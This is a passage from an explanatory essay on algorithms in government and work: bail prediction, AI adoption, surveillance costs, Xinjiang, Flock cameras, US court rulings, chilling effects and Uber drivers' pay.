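Correcting for bias can require giving a program data on race, which anti-discrimination law often tries to keep out of decisions. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for black pupils than for equally able white ones. Only a program that knows each applicant's race can learn that black students do better at college than their letters predict, and adjust for it.

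### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that software could improve on officials comes from New York City, where judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Its main measure of "crime" is missed court dates, because New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

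The model can't simply compete with the judges on all the cases, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The economists got around this by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Here is the method with invented numbers, in which a lenient and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants:

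1. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss a court date.
2. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss one. By jailing ten more people, she has prevented three failures.
3. The model ranks the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, and picks out the ten with the highest risk. The records show that six of them missed a court date.
4. If the court had jailed those ten, 80 people would have been free, as under the strict judge, but only 12 would have missed a date.

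The comparison uses only people whom a judge released, so every outcome is known. In one simulation using the real records, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

These are large effects, but they come from a simulation in which no judge received the model's advice. Real judges might ignore it, or overrule it in the wrong cases. Later work supports the claim that at least some judges make avoidable mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. An accurate model could still be unfair. Other estimates for bail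 in the city suggest that a sophisticated model would discriminate against Black defendants even if its training data left out race.

Sceptics can reply that economists were able to measure this bias because they could run the model. That is a good reply, but it depends on having access to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues say the law should require operators to store a system's data and components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

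American courts have used COMPAS, the risk score at issue in the Loomis case, for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it draws on over 130 variables that its owner doesn't disclose, yet it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Researchers found this without the formula by comparing real defendants' scores with records of who was later arrested. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about a system from its results alone. The claimants SyRI sorted had neither its results nor its risk models, so the software was at least as opaque to them as any official.

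### How slowly technology spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI will change society profoundly, but expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they treat AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, perhaps superintelligent species.

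Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. A language model is a capability, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, wider adaptation, software is tailored closely to each person. Some institutions stall before completing these stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

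The argument is compatible with AI continuing to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new model's performance, whether disappointing or brilliant, is not evidence for or against their view. Factors outside the model slow its effects. A ministry that buys a good risk model still has to obtain the records, change the law and train its staff, and its opponents can intervene at each step, as they did in France in 1974. Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim "almost tautological" to those who share their picture of how technology affects society, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to test it.

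They have since qualified the argument. In 2025 they gave little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, because they thought it would leave the outside obstacles in place. In July 2026, however, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. According to the talk's outline, he also explained why he was not very worried about it.

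The more important qualification here is that Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, distinguish their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Attackers don't have to reorganise a company before doing harm, so slow adoption doesn't protect against them. A security service is somewhere between an attacker and an ordinary company. Like a company, it has old computers and an annual budget, but it doesn't need to win customers, and in some countries it doesn't have to worry about the courts.

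Against misuse, they favour resilience, meaning many defences spread across society instead of restrictions at a single chokepoint. They think a government measure needs stronger justification the more it acts on harms that haven't occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They had restrictions on AI companies in mind, but Bostrom's "freedom tags" would burden nearly everyone on Earth to prevent harms that haven't occurred and for which they aren't responsible. Bostrom would answer that resilience fails if a weapon is deadly enough and easy enough to make.

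Critics have disputed the argument that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if the effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier inventions. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that the argument doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

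The argument that adoption will be slow also does little to counter Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is gradual by definition. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are a source of stability but "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore offers only limited reassurance, because it relies on reforms that governments may not make.

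### Seeing more without understanding more

The idea of legibility comes from the American political scientist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how governments simplify what they govern so that they can count and tax it. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began to treat a forest as a quantity of timber. They cleared mixed woodland and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, so that an official could estimate the yield from a table. The first crop did very well, but later crops did badly because the foresters had removed much of the undergrowth and wildlife, which were not in their tables but had kept the soil healthy.

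People change their behaviour when they are measured. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, and Scott recounts that peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. If software rated citizens' loyalty from their posts, cautious dissidents would post praise for the ruler, who would then have more data but a less accurate picture of the country.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). They challenge the view, held by many commentators, that AI will favour dictatorships. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, has for instance compared data to oil and China to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

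For example, suppose two towns each contain 1,000 people who dislike the government. The police expect trouble in the first, so they send nine officers there and one to the second, and each officer identifies ten dissidents. The records show 90 dissidents in the first town and ten in the second, so a model fitted to them will rate the first town nine times as disloyal. If the police then assign officers in proportion to those ratings, they will send nine-tenths of them to the first town again. The next year's records will show the same split, and the ruler will think the data have confirmed his suspicion.

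Democracies make the same kind of mistake, but Farrell and colleagues think democracies are more likely to find it. People who discover that a hiring program is biased against them can protest and seek redress. In an autocracy, leaders may never hear of the bias because its victims are afraid to complain.

Fear also affects whom the ruler listens to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model of dictatorship in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates and makes more mistakes. The model is theoretical, but if it is right, better data won't help a ruler who has dismissed everyone willing to tell him what it means.

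A ruler's poor understanding of society doesn't protect the people he rules. Scott's worst cases combine a crude official picture of society with a government strong enough to impose it and a population too weak to resist. In the 1970s Tanzania moved millions of rural people into planned villages, often onto land that didn't suit their farming. The officials' ignorance didn't prevent the policy, and it made the harm worse.

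Repression also takes less understanding than good government does. To stop a march, the police need to know who is organising it and where they live, but not why people are angry. A mostly wrong list of suspects may even frighten people more than an accurate one, because nobody can be sure how to stay off it. The information problem is therefore a better argument against the prospect of the efficient, all-knowing dictatorship that Harari imagined in 2018 than against the prospect of a cruel one. Researchers have to measure whether surveillance helps such regimes survive.

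### Software on the citizen's side

Danaher considered whether citizens could use their own software. A language model can now explain a tenancy agreement, compare two loans or draft an appeal, at any hour and at little cost. Vredenburgh's claimant, who wanted to know how weekend work would affect her benefits, could ask one. Rich people already get this sort of help from lawyers and accountants, so people who have never been able to pay for it might gain the most.

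An assistant of this kind mainly helps with one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the lack of expertise. It could explain the Dutch student-grant formula to a student. If a formula were secret or a model too complex to follow, the assistant could only guess, and a student who believed a fluent guess could base her appeal on the wrong argument.

If appeals become easier to file, tribunals will also need the capacity to hear them. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and 2% of those people appeal, producing 2,000 cases. If assistants raise the share to 10%, there will be 10,000. A tribunal that can hear only 3,000 a year will fall behind by another 7,000 each year, and people with good cases will wait behind people with bad ones. The agency can also use software to write its replies. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Justin Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan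 apply their framework to the law, where cheaper drafting is only one part of settling a dispute.

It also matters whom the assistant serves. A lawyer owes her client loyalty and confidentiality, and can lose her licence for betraying either. A company that offers free financial advice may take a commission from the lender its program recommends, and a benefits agency that runs its own chatbot saves money whenever a claimant gives up. The user can't easily tell from the answers whether they favour the provider, because she lacks the knowledge she came to the assistant for. To get useful advice, she also has to describe her debts, her illness or her quarrel with her employer, which gives whoever runs the assistant informational power over her.

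An advice charity or trade union could run an assistant with fewer conflicts of interest, though it would probably still rent the underlying model from a large company. Anyone testing such a service should count the wrong decisions it gets reversed rather than the letters it writes. They should also check whether an agency's own assistant tells people to appeal as often as an independent one does.

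## Whether everyone can be watched, and what watching achieves

Watching a whole population means collecting records, analysing them and acting on the results. Collecting became cheap first. By 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was gathering records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who had called whom, when and for how long. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, disclosed the programme that year, Congress wanted to know what it had achieved. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says the agency could point only to a single donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

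Ball, who covered the disclosures for the *Guardian*, thinks that the agency was collecting more than it could analyse and that language models have removed this limit. He is probably right about the limit, but it may not explain the poor results. Terrorists are so rare that most alarms would be false however fast the agency analysed its data. A list of calls also doesn't include what anybody said, so a language model would have no conversations to search for a plot.

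### The price of reading everything

Companies charge for language models by the token, a word fragment averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a person's messages, posts and transcribed conversations come to 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) a day, or 7.3 million tokens a year. The table gives the cost of reading them once, using 2025 list prices for one of the cheapest models and one of the strongest. The last row assumes a person who reads 250 words a minute and earns $20 an hour.

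| Reader | Price | Per person per year | For 330 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI, August 2025) | $0.05 per million tokens | $0.37 | $120 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) | $5 per million tokens | $36.50 | $12 billion |
| A human reader | $20 an hour | $7,300 | $2.4 trillion |

The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, enough to pay for either model but not for the roughly 67 million full-time human readers it would otherwise need.

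The calculation leaves out the cost of recording and transcribing conversations and of getting round the encryption on messages. It also leaves out the model's written findings, and companies charge several times more for output than for input. Comparing today's messages with last month's means paying to process last month's again. Video costs far more to process than text.

Acting on the results still takes people. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce 330,000 false alarms a day. An officer who spent half an hour on each could clear 16 in a working day, so the agency would need more than 20,000 officers on duty every day for the false alarms alone, unless the government saved the money by not checking alarms.

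### Naming the people behind anonymous accounts

People who post under a false name have mostly relied on nobody having the time to work out who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this protection in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by giving a language model with web access descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Each description was based on the user's posts but left out names and links. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

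Lermen and colleagues say those users were easy targets. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn page from their profile, which let the researchers check the answers, so they weren't trying to hide and each had a public identity for the model to find. A harder test was to match accounts belonging to the same person across film forums on Reddit. With the system set so that 99% of its matches would be right, it found 2.8% of the true matches, and older methods found none. The researchers also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The model seems to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody can fully verify this.

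Someone who reveals little in their posts may therefore still be hard to find. But at these prices an agency could try to name a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million, whereas it once had to pick a few worth a day of an investigator's time. Even in the easy test, about one name in ten belonged to someone who hadn't written the posts.

### Xinjiang

Chinese police have come closest to total surveillance in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live. Their main tool was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers used to send information to the platform and receive instructions, and a German security firm reverse-engineered it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports the results.

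Officers used the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type and religious practice. It treated people as suspicious if they used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided the front door or had any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phone. Much of the analysis was simple. For instance, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the platform could send an officer to find out why.

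In one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. According to leaked papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the authorities had held the vast majority for lawful behaviour. Errors apparently did not trouble the officials in southern Xinjiang, and Amodei expects that they would not trouble a dictator.

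The software did not replace people, though. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in a single year, and the government also sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. Xinjiang is therefore evidence that a state can watch a region closely if it's willing to use an enormous amount of labour, but it is weaker evidence about whether a ruler could manage with software alone.

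China announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Many Uyghurs are serving long prison sentences. Nearly all the leaked files predate 2020, and outside investigators can't work freely in the region, so there is little direct evidence of how the platform operates now.

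### What social credit is

China's "social credit" is a collection of separate schemes, many of which check whether companies obey regulations. The government does not give every citizen a score based on their behaviour, although many people outside China believe it does.

The best-known measure against individuals is a court blacklist of people who have not complied with a judgment, typically by not paying a debt the court thinks they could pay. They can't buy tickets for flights or the faster trains until they comply. Officials said that by the end of 2018 the restrictions had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. Some towns have tried points schemes, such as Rongcheng, on the east coast, which started each resident with 1,000 points. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confuse with the state's plans, is a commercial score run by a payments company.

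These schemes rely mostly on lists and hand-written rules, with little AI, but they can still be unjust. A person on one agency's blacklist can face penalties from many others, like the claimant in Darius and colleagues' welfare scenario whose missed appointment followed her from office to office. In December 2020 the central government told agencies they needed a legal basis for listing people, which suggests some had been punishing people without one. But a debtor on the court's list knows that he is on it and how to get off, while the people the Xinjiang platform flagged usually knew neither.

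### Buying what a warrant would be needed for

American agencies can buy records that they would otherwise have to ask a judge for. Ball explains that using an anonymous social media account just once to log in to a delivery service may link it to the user's name and address, and that federal agencies legally buy such data in bulk. The Department of Homeland Security has also increased its spending on automated surveillance. *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* describes reported contracts for adapters that turn agents' phones into biometric scanners and for a platform that uses emergency-call data to predict where incidents will happen.

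Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, calls such purchases a way around the law and says that brokers' data are often inaccurate. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban them, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate blocked it. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups were still asking Congress to close this gap in the law, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. In their letter, the groups argued that the need was more urgent because AI had made it cheaper to compile such data and work out people's habits and beliefs.

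### The Flock camera network

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and record its number plate, colour and details such as dents or bumper stickers as searchable data. CBS News' *Texas lawmakers propose banning or restricting Flock cameras* reports that the network has roughly 120,000 cameras. According to Lerer (2026), in *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence*, Flock reportedly works with over 5,000 police agencies in 49 states, and many of these agencies let one another search their records.

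To see what Flock's camera network reveals, CBS News gave Dallas police the number plate of one of its own vehicles. The cameras had photographed it 87 times in a month. That is enough to suggest where somebody works and sleeps, but a phone can supply far more location data. Google's Location History service recorded a position about 720 times a day, or about 21,600 times a month. Flock's network covers nearly everybody who drives in some areas, but only when they pass a camera. Mostly, nobody looks at a record unless an officer searches for it.

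*Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a further step at US Customs and Border Protection, where software examines all the agency's plate-reader data for "suspicious" driving and picks out cars for officers to stop. Laperruque, who campaigns for limits on the technology, points out that taking a back road or driving at odd hours could be enough to get a car picked out. He adds that Flock's own search tool already lets police look for people as well as cars.

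Individual officers have abused the network too. Zachary Klein, a policeman in Lufkin, Texas, made more than 25,000 improper searches, about 18,000 of them for plates linked to three people, including his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts and received five years in prison. Flock logs each search and asks officers for a reason, but the log is useful only if the entries are informative and someone reads them. In Dallas, officers entered the single letter "I" as the reason nearly 30,000 times in three years. Evans's *Ohio law enforcement lines up behind Flock legislation, critics question records exemption* reports that outside agencies made more than 99.8% of almost 700,000 searches in Shaker Heights, Ohio. Local supervisors could therefore have questioned very few of them.

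The public has reacted strongly. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers. Florida's transport department ordered the cameras off land beside state highways in the summer of 2026, though Action News Jax's *The Flock factor* reports that the sheriff in Jacksonville wants them back and has won a $70 million federal grant that includes money for plate readers. Texas had an estimated 13,000 Flock cameras in late August, and the number has since fallen. A $1 fee on car insurance paid for at least 3,200 of them, according to HPPR's *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency* (2026). The state senator whose bill created the fee meant it to fund work against catalytic converter theft, and was surprised to learn that it had paid for cameras. The governor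 froze state funding for the cameras, and voters then elected an opponent who had campaigned against them.

Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven in August, but the setting remains optional, as Deeplinks' *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) notes. Members of Congress have proposed barring the federal government from using the cameras or their data, according to Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026). Texas legislators have filed bills ranging from a warrant requirement to a complete ban on public agencies' use of plate readers. As of late November 2026, all of these were still proposals.

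The episode is good evidence that people can still resist surveillance. But they could see these cameras in their own streets and vote out the councils that paid for them. A database that an agency buys from a broker is harder to notice.

### What American courts allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. It has therefore become important to know whether looking something up in a database counts as a search.

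Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had Google hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, the US Supreme Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private even if a company stores it and the police want only data from a short period. The vote was 6 to 3 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). The ruling doesn't stop police from getting such data. They had a warrant in this case, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

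Judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search records from number-plate cameras. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) surveys the main rulings. In April a Virginia appeals court let police in Norfolk search Flock's records without a warrant, because anyone can see a car on the road and the cameras didn't track it continuously. On 1 October Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out the evidence in a case where an officer had looked up a month of a woman's travels across several states, apparently only because she had a California plate. A week later a county judge in Ohio ruled for the police in another case, according to Jalopnik's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that in late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge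 in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning and held that he could not speculate about what Flock's network might become.

Lewis's approach is normal for a judge. But if using a network counts as a search only once it is dense enough to follow people everywhere, the constitution offers no protection while officials are building it, when it is easiest to stop. Another federal judge, who ruled for Norfolk in January, acknowledged that the answer could change as the cameras multiply. The plaintiffs have appealed. The Supreme Court has not ruled on plate readers.

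### Intelligence agencies

The public knows least about intelligence agencies, which hold the most data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that these agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably judge the mood of messages, map who knows whom, predict movements and pick out targets. The campaign group had to infer much of this from leaked papers, procurement notices and officials' speeches. Its evidence on funding is firmer. In July 2025 the British government gave a fund that invests in technology for national security another £330 million over four years, though not all of this will go to AI. Intelligence agencies are also not bound by many of the AI rules that apply to other public bodies.

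Outside inspection is possible. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies use AI or plan to, and published an unclassified summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026).

In the United States the argument has centred on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This also brings in messages from Americans who write to them. The law expired in June 2026, after the House voted to renew it and the Senate refused to take up the bill, but collection continues. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains that existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, and that the director of national intelligence told a hearing the lapse had caused no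 substantial drop in what the agencies gather.

Oversight of Section 702 relies partly on counting how often officials search the data for Americans. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, draws on press reports of a secret court ruling. The court reportedly criticised the government for using filters to narrow broad searches to particular Americans without logging this as a search. If so, the official count omits those searches, and a low count doesn't prove that officials rarely search the data for Americans.

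### Whether surveillance suppresses dissent

The best statistical evidence on protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined almost three million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

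It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most trouble buy the most. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside a local government's control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favours protest was followed by less unrest than the same weather elsewhere. The economists infer that the technology suppressed protest, but acknowledge that they could not estimate its effect directly. Governments that buy cameras may also censor more or hire better police, and news reports miss protests that censors hide.

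They also found that companies released about 49% more software products in the two years after winning these contracts. If that holds generally, spending on repression can help pay to develop the technology used for it.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who can't tell who the dangerous opponents are has to keep everybody reasonably content, for instance by paying for public services. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county got one, it spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods.

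The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is doubtful if officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble. Still, the finding fits Kulveit and colleagues' fear that governments neglect people they don't need, and it is another reason surveillance could harm people who never oppose anyone.

Both studies suggest that surveillance can help an autocrat suppress dissent, even if Farrell and colleagues are right that AI feeds his delusions. But they don't show that surveillance makes a regime last. A ruler learns little about his deputies from street cameras, and if Caplan is right, deputies matter more than ordinary dissidents.

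### Chilling effects

Snowden's disclosures let researchers test the chilling effect that the German constitutional court had assumed in 1983, because millions of people learned within days that their internet use might be less private than they had thought.

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "car bomb". Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after June 2013, depending on the measure, and the long-term trend turned downwards. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by only a few per cent.

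Both studies compare behaviour before and after one event, so other news in those months could explain part of the change. They also measure fairly minor sacrifices, such as not looking up car bombs. Neither shows that anyone stayed away from a demonstration, which was the court's concern. But the effects appeared in countries where people are rarely imprisoned for reading an encyclopaedia, and they are probably at least as large in countries where people are.

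A chilling effect also depends on what people believe about surveillance. The NSA's phone programme can't have deterred many callers while it was secret, and a government that wants to frighten people can put up cameras that don't work.

Surveillance did longer-lasting damage in East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), compared places on either side of old district borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people on the more heavily watched side trusted one another and public institutions less, and earned less. Being watched by a camera may do less harm of this kind than being informed on by a friend.

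### Whether surveillance prevents crime

Police often justify surveillance by the crimes it helps them solve. In Dallas, detectives investigating the murder of 20-year-old Aniya Edwards found her car and a black Dodge on four Flock cameras along more than 20 miles of road, which helped lead them to a suspect. Dallas police say the cameras have helped solve about 18% of the city's homicide cases in 2026, and a Columbus police sergeant says camera data played a role in 60% of recent homicide arrests there. Both figures come from the police, and we can't tell from them how many of the murders detectives would have solved without the cameras.

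Surveillance that helps solve crimes may not prevent them. Laperruque says there is no real evidence that plate readers have caused major drops in crime, which has fallen since the pandemic in places with and without them. According to Tokson, defenders cite studies suggesting that plate readers reduce car theft, which they could do without causing a major drop in overall crime. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on ordinary security cameras and found that they cut crime by about 13%, with the largest effects in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

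Dissent is in some ways easier to stop than crime. A protest needs many people to agree on a time and place, so the police can look for the organisers beforehand, and a government that doesn't care about innocent people can arrest everyone who seems likely to come. A burglar doesn't need to tell anyone, and in a country with working courts the police must prove that they have the right person. The mass murderers Bostrom fears don't need to tell anyone either, and they are much rarer than burglars. A state could therefore build a system that breaks up demonstrations well but still can't stop these murderers.

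## How far algorithms already manage work, pay and prices

Employers can watch their staff far more easily than a government can watch a country. They know who works for them, they usually supply the equipment, and they can often cut somebody's hours or pay without proving anything in court.

### What the surveys count

For a study published in 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software at work. Four involve instructing people, for example by drawing up schedules or assigning clients. Seven involve monitoring things such as working hours, location, fatigue and the tone of phone calls. The other four are setting targets, rewarding good work, punishing poor work and ranking staff on a leaderboard.

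| Managers whose firm uses | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction tools | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring tools | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation tools | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The totals are high partly because the definition is broad. The OECD counts software that only collects data about workers, even without AI, so an electronic time clock could be enough. Asking about 15 tools also raises the total. If one firm in ten used each tool, and firms chose each tool independently of the others, 79% of firms would still have at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The broad definition and long list explain less of the American result, since more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more tools.

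Surveys of workers give lower figures than surveys of firms. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues surveyed people in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025 for the European Commission's research centre. More than a third of workers said that digital tools monitored their working hours, and about a quarter said that software allocated their working time. Both kinds of survey could be right. A firm with 1,000 staff that uses scheduling software for 50 of them counts as an adopter, but the other 950 would say that no software schedules their work.

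UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a union survey in which 34% of respondents didn't know whether their employer used algorithmic management tools. The sample wasn't representative, but most respondents worked in computing and telecoms, where people might be expected to notice. Workers who get their jobs through an app report closer control. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a November report by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which more than 40% of such workers described intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and game-like incentives.

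Managers have doubts about the tools too. Nearly two-thirds of those who use them told the OECD of at least one problem. It was unclear to 28% of them who was accountable for a wrong decision. Another problem, reported by 27%, was that they couldn't follow how the software reached its results, which leaves them unable to explain to an employee why she got the late shift. Still, 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, though nobody measured whether they had.

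### How a driver gets a job

A ride-hailing app does most of what a manager would do. The table describes the usual arrangement on Uber, though details differ between cities.

| Stage | What the software does | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Compares passengers' requests with the drivers who are free | A map of busy areas, but not how many other drivers are waiting |
| Offer | Selects a driver and calculates the pay | The pay and the route, with a few seconds to accept |
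| Trip | Records the journey and the passenger's rating, from one to five stars | An average rating, but not who gave which score |
| Deactivation | Picks out accounts with low ratings or signs of fraud | A warning, or a message that Uber has closed the account |

Uber collects ride requests for a few seconds and matches them as a group, so the nearest driver doesn't always get the job. Suppose Amir is one minute from the first passenger and two minutes from the second, while Beth is three minutes from the first and eight from the second. If Amir takes the first passenger and Beth the second, the passengers wait a total of nine minutes. If Beth takes the first and Amir the second, the total is five. This is a sensible way to run a taxi service, but Amir can see only that a closer job went to another driver.

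Drivers guess at what they aren't told about how the app works. Some suspect that turning down a badly paid trip makes the app offer them fewer trips, so they accept ones they don't want, which benefits the employer whether or not the suspicion is true.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Uber's British drivers used to know how their pay worked. The fare depended on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and had extended it across Britain by that summer. It now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it doesn't disclose. If a passenger pays £20, the driver might get £17 or £11. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger about it.

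Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working towards offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and past behaviour. This suggests that two drivers could receive different offers for the same trip.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the change using drivers' own records. British law lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. With help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, 258 drivers requested their data and shared it with the researchers. It covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber typically sent each driver 40 to 45 files, with no number linking trips to payments, so the researchers had to match them by time of day.

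They measured hourly pay in two ways, both adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. The first counts all the time a driver is logged in and available. A British employment tribunal had ruled that drivers are working for all of that time, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021. By this measure, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The second counts only the time Uber pays for, which is time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. By this measure, pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

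The two sets of figures suggest that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber recruiting too many people, which costs the company little because it doesn't pay anyone for waiting. If the drivers are right, much of the loss could have happened under the old pricing too.

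Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips it took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which an average over trips doesn't show. Suppose Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, rather than the £12.50 it would keep by taking 25% of each fare.

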